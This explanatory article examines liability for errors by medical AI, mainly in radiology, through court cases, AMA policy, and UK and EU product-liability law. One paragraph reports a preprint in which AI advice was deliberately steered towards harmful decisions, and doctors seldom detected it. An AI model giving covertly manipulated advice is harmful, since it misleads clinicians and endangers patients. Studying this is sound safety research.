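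In 2015, a 29-year-old man in Alabama went to a clinic for heart screening because his father had recently died of an inherited heart defect. Clinic staff took measurements from an ultrasound of his heart and sent them to HeartWise, a company in Texas. HeartWise entered the numbers into its software, which classified them as normal. A nurse practitioner went over the results with him and, according to his mother, told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images themselves before the man died.

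The trial court had ruled for all the defendants without a trial. In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest:

- **Negligence claim against HeartWise: failed.** The licence made the clinic's doctors responsible for interpreting results. The widow had also not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or that its software used inaccurate criteria, and she had no evidence of either.
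- **Fraud claim against HeartWise: revived.** The man may have relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic.
- **Negligence claims against the doctors and their clinic: revived.** They had never asked the trial court to dismiss these claims, so it should not have done so.
- **Fraud claim against the clinic: failed.** The man saw the advertising in its waiting room only after he had arrived for his appointment.

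So the licence was only part of the reason HeartWise won on negligence. A patient with evidence that the software was faulty might do better, though the court did not decide that. The widow's own heart expert said that the screening was designed for people in their fifties and that the clinic was wrong to use it on a man of 29. A hospital that used AI on patients outside the group it was designed for could face the same criticism.

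The fraud claim may matter more to AI companies than the negligence claim. A company whose contract describes its product as an aid for doctors could still be liable for advertising it as much more. The court allowed the fraud claim to continue but did not decide whether the advertising was false.

Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says that US courts are increasingly finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Hilbert is talking about AI in general, but the Alabama ruling shows how hard it can still be to prove negligence against a medical software company.

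A recent case in Georgia illustrates who patients tend to sue. *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a woman who had a stroke in 2024 and alleges that a misread CT and other delays left her permanently disabled. She is suing the hospital, the emergency doctor and two companies that provide remote services. Her allegations are unproven, and the report does not mention AI. If AI had analysed the scan, she could also have sued its manufacturer, and each defendant would have had a reason to blame the others.

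### Who should pay?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants new laws to move more of the liability away from doctors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA published a brief assigning separate duties to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. The brief argues that doctors should not be the last barrier between AI and patients when so much of the AI's design and use is outside their control.

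A week later, on 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a formal policy. According to Bettelheim, it seeks to protect doctors when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use, and would make AI companies carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limits. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the AMA wants to protect doctors who choose not to use AI or reject its advice.

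Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would address the penalty in Bernstein's experiment. But a law that protected every rejection would also cover a radiologist who dismissed an obvious bleed without looking properly. A narrower law could stop courts from treating disagreement with AI as negligence in itself, while still letting them judge whether the radiologist read the scan competently.

The phrase "as intended" could also cause disputes. If the manufacturer intends a radiologist to check every sentence of a draft, it can argue that a radiologist who missed an error did not use the product as intended. The protection might then fail in the cases where doctors want it. If the protection did apply but the software had no defect, the patient might have nobody to claim against.

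Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI, because its inner workings can make faults hard to find. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' association, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group has a point, since a radiologist can't inspect a model's training data and a manufacturer can't set a hospital's staffing. Responsibility could be divided according to what each party controls, with the manufacturer answering for the design and for disclosing known weaknesses, the hospital for local testing and workload, and the radiologist for the reading.

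In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors accused of malpractice, has warned that doctors could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors in systems that others built. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from June, describes one of the society's examples, in which AI misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and the cancer spreads before treatment. The society says a doctor could be fully liable for such an error under current UK law. It wants the government to class AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers and manufacturers would share the liability.

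In English NHS hospitals, the employer usually pays negligence claims, so a radiologist may have more to fear from a professional investigation than from damages. NHS Resolution, which handles these claims, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, while the previous rules still apply to older products.

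Patients won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they will still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. The directive makes this easier. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for faults they introduce through later updates as well.

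The directive doesn't settle whether an expected miss is a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect software to find every bleed. The directive also doesn't change how courts judge a radiologist's own negligence. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a companion proposal to make evidence easier to obtain in fault-based claims involving AI, but the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw that proposal.

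Radiologists disagree about how responsibility should be divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Is it fair to blame the radiologist?

A court can find a radiologist negligent without deciding that they deserve moral blame. It compares their work with what a competent radiologist would have done, and being tired or overloaded is usually a poor defence. Moral blame normally also requires that the radiologist could have known something was wrong and could have acted on it without unreasonable effort.

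How much blame a radiologist deserves for an error depends partly on how much time they had. A radiologist who takes about 8 minutes to read a normal brain CT can read 60 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose a hospital introduces AI drafts and then assigns 120 scans to each shift, leaving 4 minutes for each, and the radiologist signs a draft that omits a bleed. They could have found the bleed by spending 8 minutes on that scan, but they couldn't spend 8 minutes on all 120 and had no way of knowing which one needed it. The managers who set the workload deserve more of the blame, especially if radiologists had warned them. A radiologist who had plenty of time and signed the draft after ten seconds would deserve much more.

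Responsibility also depends on what the radiologist was told about the software. A radiologist who knows that it often misses blood in the brain's fluid-filled chambers can check them carefully on every scan. If the manufacturer or the hospital withheld that fact, it is unfair to blame the radiologist for trusting the software there as much as elsewhere. The AMA raises a similar problem with AI treatment advice, which may look plausible even when it is based on incomplete test results that the doctor cannot check.

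Some AI errors may be so hard to spot that almost no doctor would catch them. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed, in which 225 doctors made decisions about written cases of critical brain illness with AI advice. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the doctors made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% without the steering. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation. Ordinary AI errors may be easier to notice because they are not designed to mislead. But if nearly every doctor misses an error, it is hard to blame one of them for missing it.

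Hindsight makes it harder to judge a missed finding fairly. Berlin pointed out that once jurors have seen an abnormality on an image, it can look so obvious that they struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI mark on the image could strengthen this effect. Jurors would see the box around a real bleed, but not the dozens of boxes around harmless features that the radiologist had correctly dismissed that week.

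Even a very good radiologist will miss some of the AI's errors. One who catches 95 of every 100 has done well, but each of the 5 missed errors may look avoidable when a court examines it alone. It can be reasonable to blame a radiologist for a particular lapse, but not for lacking a perfect record, since nobody has one.

There is still a good reason to hold the person who signs the report responsible for errors. If responsibility is spread across the radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer, each may assume that another will catch the error. A radiologist who expects to answer for a report has a strong reason to look at the scan. But this works only if the radiologist can refuse an unsafe workload or stop using a bad product. Otherwise, the threat of blame adds stress without making patients safer.

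An injured patient can be compensated without anyone blaming a radiologist who did not behave badly. Vicarious liability already makes hospitals pay for mistakes that their managers did not make, and strict product liability makes manufacturers pay without proof of carelessness.

Radiologists can't fairly be blamed for errors in autonomous AI reports, because they never had the chance to read the scans. They may still feel responsible. *Radiologist burnout* warns that radiologists who hand over scans to AI while knowing that it is imperfect may suffer moral injury, the distress of taking part in something one believes is wrong.

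When a resident makes an error, the record normally names the resident and the attending, and both can explain what they did. An AI-assisted report may name only the radiologist who signed it, although other people chose the software, set its threshold and decided how many scans the radiologist would check. If the hospital recorded those decisions, the software version and the AI's original draft, a patient could more easily find out who was at fault.
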